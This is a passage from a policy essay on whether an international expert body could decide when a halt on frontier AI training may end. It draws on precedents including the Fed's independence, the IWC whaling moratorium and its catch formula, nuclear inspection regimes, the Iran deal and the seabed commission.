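The agency should have instruments that are likely to work and outside experts who can check its reasoning. Economists broadly agree that higher interest rates reduce inflation, even if they argue about how fast. A compute limit stops very large training runs, but as algorithms improve, compute gradually becomes a weaker guide to how dangerous a model is. Many AI researchers could critique a panel's work if it published enough for them to examine. I think a national panel would partly meet these conditions, but one set up between rivals who want to keep their evidence secret would come closer to failing them.

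The hardest condition to meet is that unelected officials should not make big choices about who gains and who loses, about society's values, or about the distribution of political power. Interest rates do move money between savers and borrowers, and central banks drew criticism after 2008 for raising the price of assets that the rich mostly own. But a decision to resume training could have far larger effects, because it might determine which country leads in AI and expose people everywhere to a risk that their governments never accepted. A panel with full discretion would fall far short of this condition. A certification trigger would do better because it leaves those choices to the states.

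Finally, Tucker expects a legislature to supervise the agency, and he relies on officials who care about the public esteem that comes with doing the job well. Central bankers regularly defend their decisions before parliamentary committees. There is no world parliament to question an AI panel, and a council of states would be a poor replacement if its members cared mainly about which countries the experts favored. Esteem is also harder to rely on when countries are rivals, because a Chinese scientist who voted to approve an American training run might be admired in California but considered a traitor at home.

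Together, the tests support a narrow delegation, in which experts apply a standard that states have written and perhaps tighten the compute limit as algorithms improve. They give little support to a panel that decides for itself how much danger the world should accept.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Even a central bank with more than a century of history can have trouble keeping its independence. The seven governors on the Fed's board serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". No president had tried until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. He accused her of making false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the board. Cook denies this and says he wants to remove her because of her votes on interest rates. The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture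 a Case*, a commentary hostile to the president, quotes him calling her "an automatic no vote" on lowering them.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote that she had a right to notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it, and that "cause" had to meet a substantial threshold. Otherwise, he reasoned, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would know this whenever they voted. But the majority did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and it left Trump free to try again. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that future presidents can still fire governors if they build a more careful case. On the same day, the court allowed Trump to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, so most other agencies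 can't count on similar protection.

Trump tried again in October, when he set up a three-member "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations against Lisa Cook and recommend whether he had cause to remove her, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. All three members hold posts in his administration, and one of them, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said there was cause. The White House moved the hearing from early November to 14 December, as Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports. Lawyers for both sides had meanwhile asked the district court to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026).

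Cook's lawyer announced on 17 November that Cook would not take part in a process whose result he considered predetermined. He objected to Hassett's presence and to the rules for exchanging documents, which required Cook to hand hers over at once but let her see the White House's only seven days before the hearing (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*). The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the committee had warned it might hold her absence against her. In early December she was still in office, and the hearing had not taken place.

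Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, also came under pressure when the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of him over the cost of building renovations. It dropped the inquiry after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice of successor, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). That successor, Kevin Warsh, took over in May and has spoken to Trump several times in calls that do not appear in his published calendar. Yet the Fed raised rates in September against the president's wishes. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026), published in early December, reports that the Fed was expected to raise them again that month.

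So far the Fed has kept control of interest rates, but its legal protection survived by a single vote, and the Fed also needed a senator willing to defy a president of his own party. An international AI body would start without such allies. Its members would need long terms, and the treaty would have to define the grounds for removal and name an independent tribunal to judge them. Cook could at least take her case to judges whom the president can't dismiss, whereas the MIRI agreement lets the Executive Council recall the Director-General and sends disputes to that same Council.

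## Why was the scientific exit from the whaling moratorium never used?

In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) agreed to stop commercial whaling, partly because they didn't know how many whales they could safely kill. Their scientists spent years working out an answer and agreed on it unanimously, but the moratorium is still in force. The moratorium is probably the closest precedent for a halt that research is supposed to end.

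### A promise to consider

Any country can join the IWC, whether or not it hunts whales, and each member has one vote. The limits on whaling are in a binding annex called the Schedule, which members can change only with three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 they set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, one vote more than they needed. Indigenous hunts and whaling for research continued under separate rules.

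Under the new clause, printed in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, the Commission would keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 it would complete a "comprehensive assessment" and "consider" other catch limits. The clause didn't specify what the assessment had to find, or what the Commission had to do in response. If members didn't agree on new limits, the limits stayed at zero, and slightly more than a quarter of the votes could now block a change.

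*The 'moratorium'*, the IWC's history of the dispute, gives two of the reasons for the vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale populations to set catch limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. More research could help only with the scientific uncertainty. Governments could vote for the same clause whether they expected whaling to resume or hoped it never would.

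### How the scientists' formula sets a quota

The IWC's Scientific Committee, which had about 100 members, knew that its data on whales were poor and would stay poor. It therefore designed the Revised Management Procedure (RMP), a method that accounts for this uncertainty. The core of the RMP is the catch limit algorithm, which needs two kinds of data: the number of whales killed in each past year, and survey estimates of how many are alive, with a measure of each estimate's reliability.

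Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, give the details. The algorithm first reconstructs the history of the population:

P(t+1) = P(t) − C(t) + 1.4184 × μ × P(t) × [1 − (P(t) ÷ P(0))²]

P(t) is the number of whales at the start of year t, C(t) the catch that year, P(0) the number before whaling began and μ a measure of how productive the population is. The last term is natural growth, which falls to zero as the population returns to its original size. The quota for a known population would be:

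L = γ × μ × (D − IPL) × P if D is above IPL, and otherwise L = 0

Here P is the current population and D is that population as a share of its original size. The slope γ is typically set to 3 and the protection level IPL to 0.54. Nobody may hunt a population at or below 54% of its original size.

Suppose 20,000 whales remain of an original 27,000, so D is 0.74, and μ is 0.01. The quota is 3 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 20,000, or 120 whales. Natural growth would add about 128 that year, so the population would still increase slightly. If only 14,000 whales remained, the quota would be zero.

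In practice nobody knows D or μ, so the algorithm calculates a quota for many combinations of values and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the surveys. The official limit is the quota with about 41% of the weight below it, which is a little more cautious than the median. Without survey data, the algorithm would treat every value of D from 0 to 1 as equally likely. More than half the weight would then fall at or below the protection level and the quota would be zero, so a country that wants to hunt has to pay for surveys first.

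The Committee tested the method on simulated whales. A computer tracked the true population but gave the algorithm only imperfect surveys and catch records. The computer then removed the whales the quota allowed and repeated the process for a hundred simulated years. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2024) reports that the tests covered a wide range of errors in the data and in scientists' understanding of how whale populations grow. For real hunts, the RMP also divides the ocean into small areas when scientists are unsure which groups of whales mix, so that whalers can't take a whole quota from one vulnerable group.

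One setting required a value judgment. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) describe how scientists could tune the algorithm so that a slow-growing population would typically stand at 60%, 66% or 72% of its natural level after a century. The right level can't be determined from biology alone, so the choice belonged to governments. Britain divides monetary policy between its government and the Bank of England in much the same way. But whale scientists had an easier job than an AI panel would, because they could simulate a century of whaling in advance. Nobody has a comparable model of what AI systems trained with ten times more compute would do.

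### The Commission says no, then yes, then nothing

The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the RMP in 1993, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its meeting in Kyoto that May. The British biologist Philip Hammond resigned as the Committee's chairman. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* quotes his letter, in which he asked what the Committee was for if its "unanimous recommendations on a matter of primary importance are treated with contempt". He pointed out that adopting the RMP would not have ended the moratorium. The Commission would still have had to decide whether whales could be killed humanely and who would watch the whalers.

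In a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. The reader also objected that nobody outside the Committee had confirmed its simulations. An American review that autumn, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Report of Independent Scientific Peer Review of the Catch Limit Algorithm* (1994), partly answered this objection. The reviewers found the algorithm robust and conservative in the tests so far, but wanted more tests before fully trusting it. The agency's preliminary view was that the Commission could reasonably adopt the RMP in principle and hold back quotas until scientists had done those tests.

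In May 1994 the Commission accepted the RMP. The IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) noted that the Scientific Committee considered the reviewers' concerns resolved, but it barred use of the procedure until members had agreed on an inspection system and written the whole package into the Schedule. It also noted that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. Even with the package complete, the Commission would have to approve each quota.

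At the same meeting, members voted 23 to 1, with 6 abstentions, to create a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, according to the IWC's *Final Press Release* (1994). Even so, Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994), from the animal welfare press, warned that the moratorium might end within a year.

The inspection talks lasted twelve years. Hansard (1995), the record of the UK Parliament, shows a British minister already reporting little progress in June 1995. In 1998 IWC members agreed that the limits would cover every whale killed by people, including those caught in fishing nets or hit by ships. By 2001 they still disagreed about how many international observers to send, how to track ships, how quickly whalers should report a kill, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales so that inspectors could identify illegal meat, and who would pay.

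In 2004 the Commission's Danish chair, Henrik Fischer, proposed a compromise. The moratorium would end on a fixed date, but for an initial period, perhaps five years, whalers could hunt only in their own countries' waters. Most boats would carry inspectors or observers, and governments would keep DNA registers and test meat on sale. Some members found the inspections, the animal welfare rules or the limits on research whaling too weak. Others objected to any link between adopting the rules and lifting the moratorium. Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast and got 23. In 2006 the working group declared an impasse.

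Members tried again in 2010 with a broader deal, but that failed too. According to the IWC (2010), the hardest points were the catch limits and international trade. In 2018 the Commission rejected another Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling, and on 26 December Japan announced that it would leave the Commission, with effect from 30 June 2019.

Japan then used the IWC's formula to set catch limits outside the IWC. Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* calculates a quota of 174 sei whales from an estimated 34,718, about half of one percent. Fisheries Agency of Japan documents show that Japan later calculated limits for fin whales in the same way. Norway, which was not bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected, also uses the formula. Both countries tuned it to 60%, the least cautious of the three levels, whereas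 the version before the Commission in 1993 would have let populations recover to more than 70%, according to The Independent. The scientists' work therefore ended up governing commercial hunts, but the hunting countries chose the level of caution.

### Recruiting voters

Both sides also tried to change who was voting. Most of the countries that joined between 1976 and 1982 were wealthy and had no whaling industry, and they helped create the majority for the moratorium. The countries that later joined the pro-whaling side were mostly poorer, and included landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Critics have long accused Japan of paying for these votes with foreign aid.

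Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, tested the accusation with aid data from 1982 to 2006 and IWC voting records from 1991 onwards. He compared the aid a country received before and after it joined the pro-whaling side, and compared Japan's aid with that of the US, Britain and France, which opposed whaling. Japanese aid rose by about $9 per inhabitant in each of the two years after the switch, then stayed about $18 higher. The average developing country received about $7 per inhabitant from Japan. For a country of about 70,000 people, such as Dominica, an extra $18 per inhabitant comes to about $1.3 million a year, which is a small sum for a vote in an international organisation.

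The timing supports the accusation that Japan paid for votes, because its aid rose only after countries had switched. The comparison can't prove it, since something else may have drawn these countries closer to Japan at the same time. Small Caribbean islands also account for much of the effect. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by around $19 per inhabitant, but it had begun to fall before the switch, so some countries may have moved towards Japan because their old donors were losing interest.

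Recruiting pro-whaling countries to the Commission never came close to ending the moratorium. By 2005 the pro-whaling side included 25 aid recipients, but new members from Europe were joining the other side. In 2006 Japan's allies won a simple majority for a declaration criticising the Commission, but the declaration changed no catch limits. Lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority, which made buying enough votes too expensive but also made it easy for the moratorium's defenders to block any change.

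An AI council with few members would be harder to pack than the one in MIRI's earlier draft, which has elected seats and decides by majority vote. A government with billions of dollars at stake in a training run could easily offer more for votes than Japan did.

### Did states break their promise?

Hammond complained that governments had asked for scientific advice and then ignored it. This was largely fair in 1993, when the Commission refused even to adopt a method for setting catch limits, which would not in itself have allowed any whaling. But the 1982 clause required the Commission only to consider new limits, and it spent more than a decade doing so. The whaling countries' expectation was reasonable, but the text gave them little basis for enforcing it.

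If a halt on AI training used the same verb, Canada's laboratory could convince every expert on the panel that its control method worked and still be entitled only to a discussion. Tuna treaties offer stronger wording. ICCAT (2023), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, noted that its members had often struggled to set catches from scientific advice and argued that rules agreed in advance worked better. Under ICCAT's (2024) draft for North Atlantic swordfish, the commission "shall adopt" the limit its formula gives unless the scientists identify exceptional circumstances. This is stricter than a presumptive recommendation, because members can't simply vote the result down.

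But tuna commissions consist largely of countries that want to fish, and they argue mostly about how much. Many IWC members no longer wanted anyone to hunt whales. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* says that Britain opposes all whaling apart from limited hunting by indigenous communities. Neither a healthy whale population nor a perfect inspection scheme would give such a government a reason to support resuming whaling.

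Governments are entitled to change their aims, and voters who think it wrong to kill whales needn't defer to a population biologist. But the treaty's official purpose still included the "orderly development of the whaling industry". Opponents of whaling could block every proposal under that treaty without persuading the other members to change its purpose. Scientists and diplomats spent years on conditions that would not have won those opponents' votes even if they had been met.

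An AI halt could easily end up in the same position. Some governments might sign because they fear losing control of the systems, and others because they don't want machines to replace human workers, however safe the machines are. The second group would have no reason to vote for Canada's request, but might find it easier to keep asking for another safety test than to state their real objection. Stronger wording about expert findings would not solve this, and governments that cared about jobs might refuse to sign it. Negotiators could instead separate the decision about safety from the decision about whether states want the technology, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* does with its two conditions, and have states vote openly on the second. If a laboratory's request was refused, it would then at least know which decision had gone against it.

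A more sympathetic explanation for the delay is distrust. The Soviet Union had cheated on a large scale, and quotas do not protect whales if ships ignore them. The algorithm also depends on catch records, although the Committee had tested how it coped with errors in them. It was therefore reasonable in 1994 to insist on inspections before allowing any hunt. That argument was weaker by 2004, when Fischer's package offered observers and DNA tests. Some members still refused to link any set of rules to the end of the moratorium. Distrust probably explains why the talks began and why some undecided governments supported them, but the change in aims better explains why they never finished.

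The International Whaling Commission could maintain its ban without the inspection system it required before whaling could resume. A limit on AI training compute would need inspectors from the first day, so part of the inspection system would already exist when a country applied to resume training. States would still have to agree on how to supervise larger training runs and the models they produce, and the whaling talks suggest that they should do so before signing. Otherwise, any government that dislikes the experts' finding can delay resumption by disputing the inspection rules.

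The vague clause's one clear benefit was that it helped get the moratorium adopted. It also led Japan, the IWC's most determined whaling member, to leave 37 years later. The Commission could withstand this because few countries want to hunt whales and Japan confined its commercial hunt to its own waters. A halt on frontier AI could not survive the departure of the United States or China. If either signed believing that good evidence would end the halt, and then saw other states consider the evidence for a decade, it would probably leave and start training.

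## Why do states keep security decisions away from international technical bodies?

Opponents of whaling fought hard to keep control of a decision that did not affect their own safety. Governments guard decisions about weapons even more closely. They let international inspectors count centrifuges and monitor for nuclear tests, but usually decide for themselves what the findings mean and how to respond.

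### What a state gives up

Political scientists use the term "sovereignty cost" for the control over its own choices that a state loses when it accepts another body's authority. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) quotes Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's 2000 description of a range of such losses. At the low end, a state gets an outcome it dislikes on one issue, as the US would if an AI body refused one American training run. A larger loss is authority over a whole subject, such as how large a model anyone in the country may train. At the high end, the outside body interferes with something basic to statehood, for example by giving orders directly to a state's citizens.

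The same rule can require one state to give up much more than another. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic, which in theory accept the same limits on nuclear weapons from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The Dominican Republic could not build a bomb and has no interest in one, so only Iran gives anything up. A strong AI body would likewise require little of most countries. The governments most eager to create one may therefore be those it would restrict least, while the US and China would give up the most.

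Bradley and Kelley also warn that the term can mislead, because signing a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty and can give a state control it would otherwise lack. No country can protect itself from a dangerous AI system by regulating only its own laboratories. A halt would give each government some say over training in other countries.

How much a state gives up depends partly on the task it delegates. Bradley and Kelley count it as international delegation whenever at least two states together empower an international body, even if it may only give advice. They list eight kinds of delegation, and a halt to frontier AI training could use all of them.

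| Kind of authority | Example under a halt |
|---|---|
| Legislative | Amending the treaty over a member's objection |
| Regulatory | Changing the compute limit in a technical annex |
| Adjudicative | Settling a dispute about whether a state broke the limit |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Inspecting data centres |
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which changes the council may vote on |
| Research and advice | Reporting on whether a control method works |
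| Policy implementation | Running a shared safety laboratory |
| Redelegation | Hiring an outside group to test models |

States give up more control when they let experts change the compute limit than when they only ask for advice. They also give up more when the body is more independent, and a vague mandate makes a body more independent because it leaves more to interpret. States would therefore give up more control by telling a body to allow training when it is safe than by telling it to check whether a model had passed a written test.

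Bradley and Kelley think states give up especially much when they delegate security decisions to an international body, because those decisions concern the preservation of the state. They add that states can delegate less than they appear to, since governments may require approvals and set voting rules that leave the body almost no discretion.

### What states delegate in practice

*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) examined a large data set of agreements from the UN's treaty collection and found that almost half delegated something. The most common task was settling disputes, often through an existing court or arbitration tribunal. States were more likely to turn to an outside body when they had trouble enforcing an agreement, faced uncertainty, or had many partners with differing interests.

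A halt on AI training would involve enforcement problems, great uncertainty and deep differences between members, so Koremenos's results suggest that states would see some use for an outside body. But a tribunal that settles a dispute usually applies a rule the states have already accepted to past events, whereas a body deciding whether to resume training would have to judge the danger of systems that did not exist yet.

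*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scored 72 organisations, as they stood in 2010, for delegation and pooling on scales from 0 to 1. Delegation is how much authority states give to independent bodies, mainly the organisation's own secretariat. Pooling is how far states bind themselves to joint decisions, for instance by accepting majority votes. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02, so a government that trusts an organisation's staff to prepare decisions may still refuse to be outvoted.

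NATO, the Western military alliance, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe each scored 0.28 for delegation and zero for pooling. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which deal with money, had the highest pooling scores, and the European Union had the highest delegation score.

These scores fit the idea that states keep a veto over security, but they don't prove it. The Benelux union and the Southern African Customs Union scored the same as NATO, so governments also keep the veto for other reasons. Hooghe and Marks argue that governments resist majority voting when they fear a decision could cause them political trouble at home, and accept it more readily in large organisations, where a single veto can easily block everything. A two-member AI council would face little pressure from its size to drop the veto, and a decision about AI could cause governments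 a lot of political trouble at home.

### Inspectors find the facts and governments judge them

States usually leave inspection to technical staff and keep the decisions for themselves, as they do at the IAEA. The agency's inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. They report any violation to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states. If the Board finds the country in non-compliance, it reports this to the UN Security Council, which decides on any sanctions. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto them.

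In November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years and breached its obligations. The agency's Board of Governors did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in small quantities. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The difference was defensible because South Korea's experiments were much smaller than Iran's programme and its government cooperated, but the diplomats on the Board made that judgment rather than the agency's inspectors.

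The arrangement lets inspectors report what they see without having to choose the punishment, but it only partly protects them from blame. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, but Iran accused the agency of helping to justify it and suspended cooperation in July.

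The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 leaves even more of the judgment to states. Its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detect earthquakes, underwater sounds, pressure waves in the air and radioactive traces. The staff process the data and send the results to governments, but under the treaty each government makes the final judgment about whether an event was a nuclear explosion. An on-site inspection would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 states on the Executive Council. The network already operates, although the treaty is not in force and neither the US nor China has ratified it.

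Shared data can still restrain a government that makes the final decision itself. In August 1997, American officials suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test near its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Independent seismologists used data from several countries to locate the seismic event under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and a panel convened by the CIA later concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion. An AI body that published its test results could similarly make weak safety claims hard to defend. But a laboratory can refuse to give the body access to its models, while seismologists can record an explosion from other countries without permission.

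### Iraq's broken exchange

In 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would oversee most of this, while the IAEA handled the nuclear part. In return, the ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

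The inspectors' findings alone could not end the ban, because the Council had to agree and the US or Britain could veto the decision. The conditions for lifting the ban on imports were even vaguer, since the Council could consider the Iraqi government's policies in general.

American leaders soon said that disarmament would not be enough to end sanctions. In May 1991, weeks after the resolution, President George H. W. Bush said he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. That November, President Bill Clinton said sanctions would remain "until the end of time or as long as he lasts".

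A government in Iraq's position has reason to disarm if

p × V > K

where p is the chance that disarming will bring relief, V the value of that relief and K what the government thinks it loses by giving up its weapons. Suppose relief was worth $100 billion to Iraq and the weapons $10 billion. Iraq would then have reason to disarm if it saw more than a one-in-ten chance of relief. A permanent member that announces it will keep sanctions anyway pushes that chance towards zero.

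This doesn't explain everything Iraq did. It gave inspectors a false account of its weapons in April 1991, before Bush had made his remark. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, with no inspectors present to confirm it. Iraq went on obstructing inspections, and did not admit until 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, that it had put biological agents into weapons. But by the late 1990s, its leaders had good reason to doubt that a full confession would end the sanctions.

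Iraq suspected the UN weapons inspectors of spying. Their agency, UNSCOM, depended on governments for aerial photographs, tips and equipment to intercept the communications of Iraqi units hiding weapons. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. Iraq had complained of espionage for years, often as an excuse to keep inspectors out, and the reports made the complaint much harder to dismiss.

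By then inspections had stopped. Iraq broke off cooperation on 31 October 1998, the same day Clinton signed a law supporting the removal of Saddam's government. The inspectors returned briefly, then left for good in December, just before the US and Britain bombed Iraq. A successor inspectorate entered Iraq four years later and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by the time the US-led invasion began in March 2003. The Council lifted most of the sanctions that May. Iraq had been without its main banned weapons for years, but the sanctions stayed until Saddam had fallen, as George H. W. Bush had said in 1991 they would.

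Sanctions and inspections helped to disarm Iraq even though the promise of relief was doubtful, but that doubt removed much of Iraq's reason to prove that it had disarmed. Under an AI halt, if no evidence from a Chinese laboratory could win American consent, opening the laboratory would expose its secrets and gain China nothing. Espionage would also be a risk from the start, because Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies help to locate AI chips.

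### The Iran deal let a report trigger relief

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal made an inspectors' report much more powerful. Iran agreed with the US, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. In return, the other parties agreed in advance which sanctions would end once the IAEA verified these and other steps.

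The International Atomic Energy Agency reported on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done what it promised, and sanctions relief began that day. Neither the agency's Board nor the UN Security Council had to vote again. The US had signed its sanctions waivers months earlier, and they took effect once the secretary of state confirmed that the agency had verified Iran's work. The inspectors had to check whether Iran had completed a list of physical tasks, and did not have to judge whether it could be trusted.

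The deal also used the broader question of whether all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Further restrictions would end after eight years, or sooner if the agency concluded that it was, so the inspectors could bring relief forward but couldn't hold it up indefinitely.

Washington and its allies kept a way to restore the old UN sanctions on Iran, known as snapback. Any of the six powers could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep the relief in place, and a permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China disputed the move's legality.

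The trigger worked, but President Trump pulled the US out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected to the deal's terms, including their expiry dates and the lack of limits on missiles. Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits the following year. Experts can settle whether a state has met a condition, but their findings do little to keep a government in a deal whose terms it no longer accepts.

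### Geologists and the seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives an expert commission a role in setting permanent rights to the seabed. Every coastal state controls the minerals of its continental shelf, the seabed off its coast, out to 200 nautical miles. It can claim a wider shelf if the seabed is a natural extension of its land. Under one test, the sediment at a given point must be at least 1% as thick as the point's distance from the foot of the continental slope, where the seabed begins to flatten out.

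The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf checks states' claims about where their continental shelves end. States elect its 21 members, who are specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography, but the members serve in a personal capacity. A state submits its data, and the commission recommends where the outer limit should run. If the state sets its limit on the basis of the recommendations, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes that limit "final and binding".

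The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf can recommend the outer limit of a state's shelf but can't impose it, because the state has to adopt it. A state that disagrees with the recommendations can make a new submission, and the process can take decades. Russia filed its first claim in 2001, and the commission asked for more evidence about the Arctic. Russia submitted a revised Arctic claim in 2015 and received largely favourable recommendations in 2023.

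The commission also avoids the most political cases. Under its rules, it cannot consider a claim to disputed waters unless every party to the dispute agrees. When Malaysia and Vietnam made a joint claim in the South China Sea in 2009, China objected and the commission deferred the case.

One reason states accept this, according to Bradley and Kelley, is that delegation over international waters takes away fewer of their traditional powers than delegation over their territory or citizens, and may give them recognised rights they previously lacked. For example, a government that submits data to the commission may gain rights to more seabed.

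### What would carry over to AI

Under the Iran and seabed arrangements, experts answered narrow questions, and states had agreed beforehand what would follow from the answers. Governments could also back out. Canada could get a similar arrangement for one supervised training run, but the equivalent of snapback would have to take effect before the run finished, because states can't take back a model once it has been copied.

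Rivals would be less willing to accept a favourable finding on AI training than one on the seabed or Iran's nuclear programme. Russia's wider continental shelf takes nothing that most other states were using, and Iran received sanctions relief only after giving up equipment that had worried its opponents. A laboratory that passes a safety test would gain a more capable system, which might worry other governments even if it was perfectly controllable. Limiting the experts to uncontested requests, as the seabed commission is limited, would probably exclude any request that would let an American or Chinese company pull ahead.

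### What Washington and Beijing have said

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that progress depended on the freedom of independent nations, not on bureaucratic management, and called a preoccupation with existential risk an obstacle. In its AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, the administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies had tried to shape technical standards.

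Competition is another reason. Berkowitz reports that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, Chinese developers might catch up in about six months. This is partly why they propose a joint halt, but the same estimate gives an American president reason to fear one, since China might secretly break it.

The US also objects to international bodies that can't give orders. In February 2026 it voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, which can only assess evidence and advise, and the US representative called the panel an overreach by the UN. Yet in September 2025 Trump had proposed an AI-based system to verify the ban on biological weapons. His administration evidently sees some use for international verification, at least when the US leads it.

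Chinese officials speak much more favourably of international governance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the suggested headquarters. He said governance was fragmented and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese policy documents favour a central role for the United Nations and more help for developing countries. They also object to barriers that keep technology from other countries, which include American restrictions on chips.

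The same documents insist on respect for national sovereignty. The proposed organisation would promote cooperation and common standards, and China has not suggested giving it power to stop a Chinese training run. Beijing may also suspect that a halt would preserve an American lead, since whoever had the best models beforehand would still have them afterwards. China's support for the organisation is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a binding decision on when training may resume.

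The US and China have kept their AI dialogue between government officials. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings said Trump has more freedom to hold such talks because he believes America is ahead. If so, Trump might become less willing to cooperate as China caught up.

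Both sides would have to give up less to a body that only established facts. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Technical staff trusted by both could examine the logs and report where the agents came from and what they did. Each government would still decide for itself what had happened and how to respond, as states do after a suspicious tremor under the test ban treaty.

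## Would national constitutions allow binding authority?

A government might want an international body to decide when training may resume but lack the legal power to hand over that decision. A government that joins such a body promises other states that it will respect the body's decisions, and it may also tell its own courts and officials to treat those decisions as law. Constitutions usually make the promise much easier than the change to domestic law. But if a government makes only the promise, a developer can ignore the body without breaking any law that domestic courts would enforce.

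### The methyl bromide lawsuit

The closest American case grew out of the methyl bromide exemptions under the Montreal Protocol. For 2005 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses. It could produce or import up to 7,659 tonnes of that amount and had to take the rest from existing stocks. The parties also decided that governments should take available stocks into account before authorising new production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole year's allocation. It also let users without an exemption draw on those stocks.

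The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA. The Clean Air Act lets the agency grant exemptions only to the extent that they are consistent with the Protocol, and NRDC argued that they also had to be consistent with the parties' later decisions. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". The Protocol only committed states to reach an agreement later, and he thought American courts could not enforce the result. He compared the Protocol to a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he reasoned, nobody would think that American law had changed.

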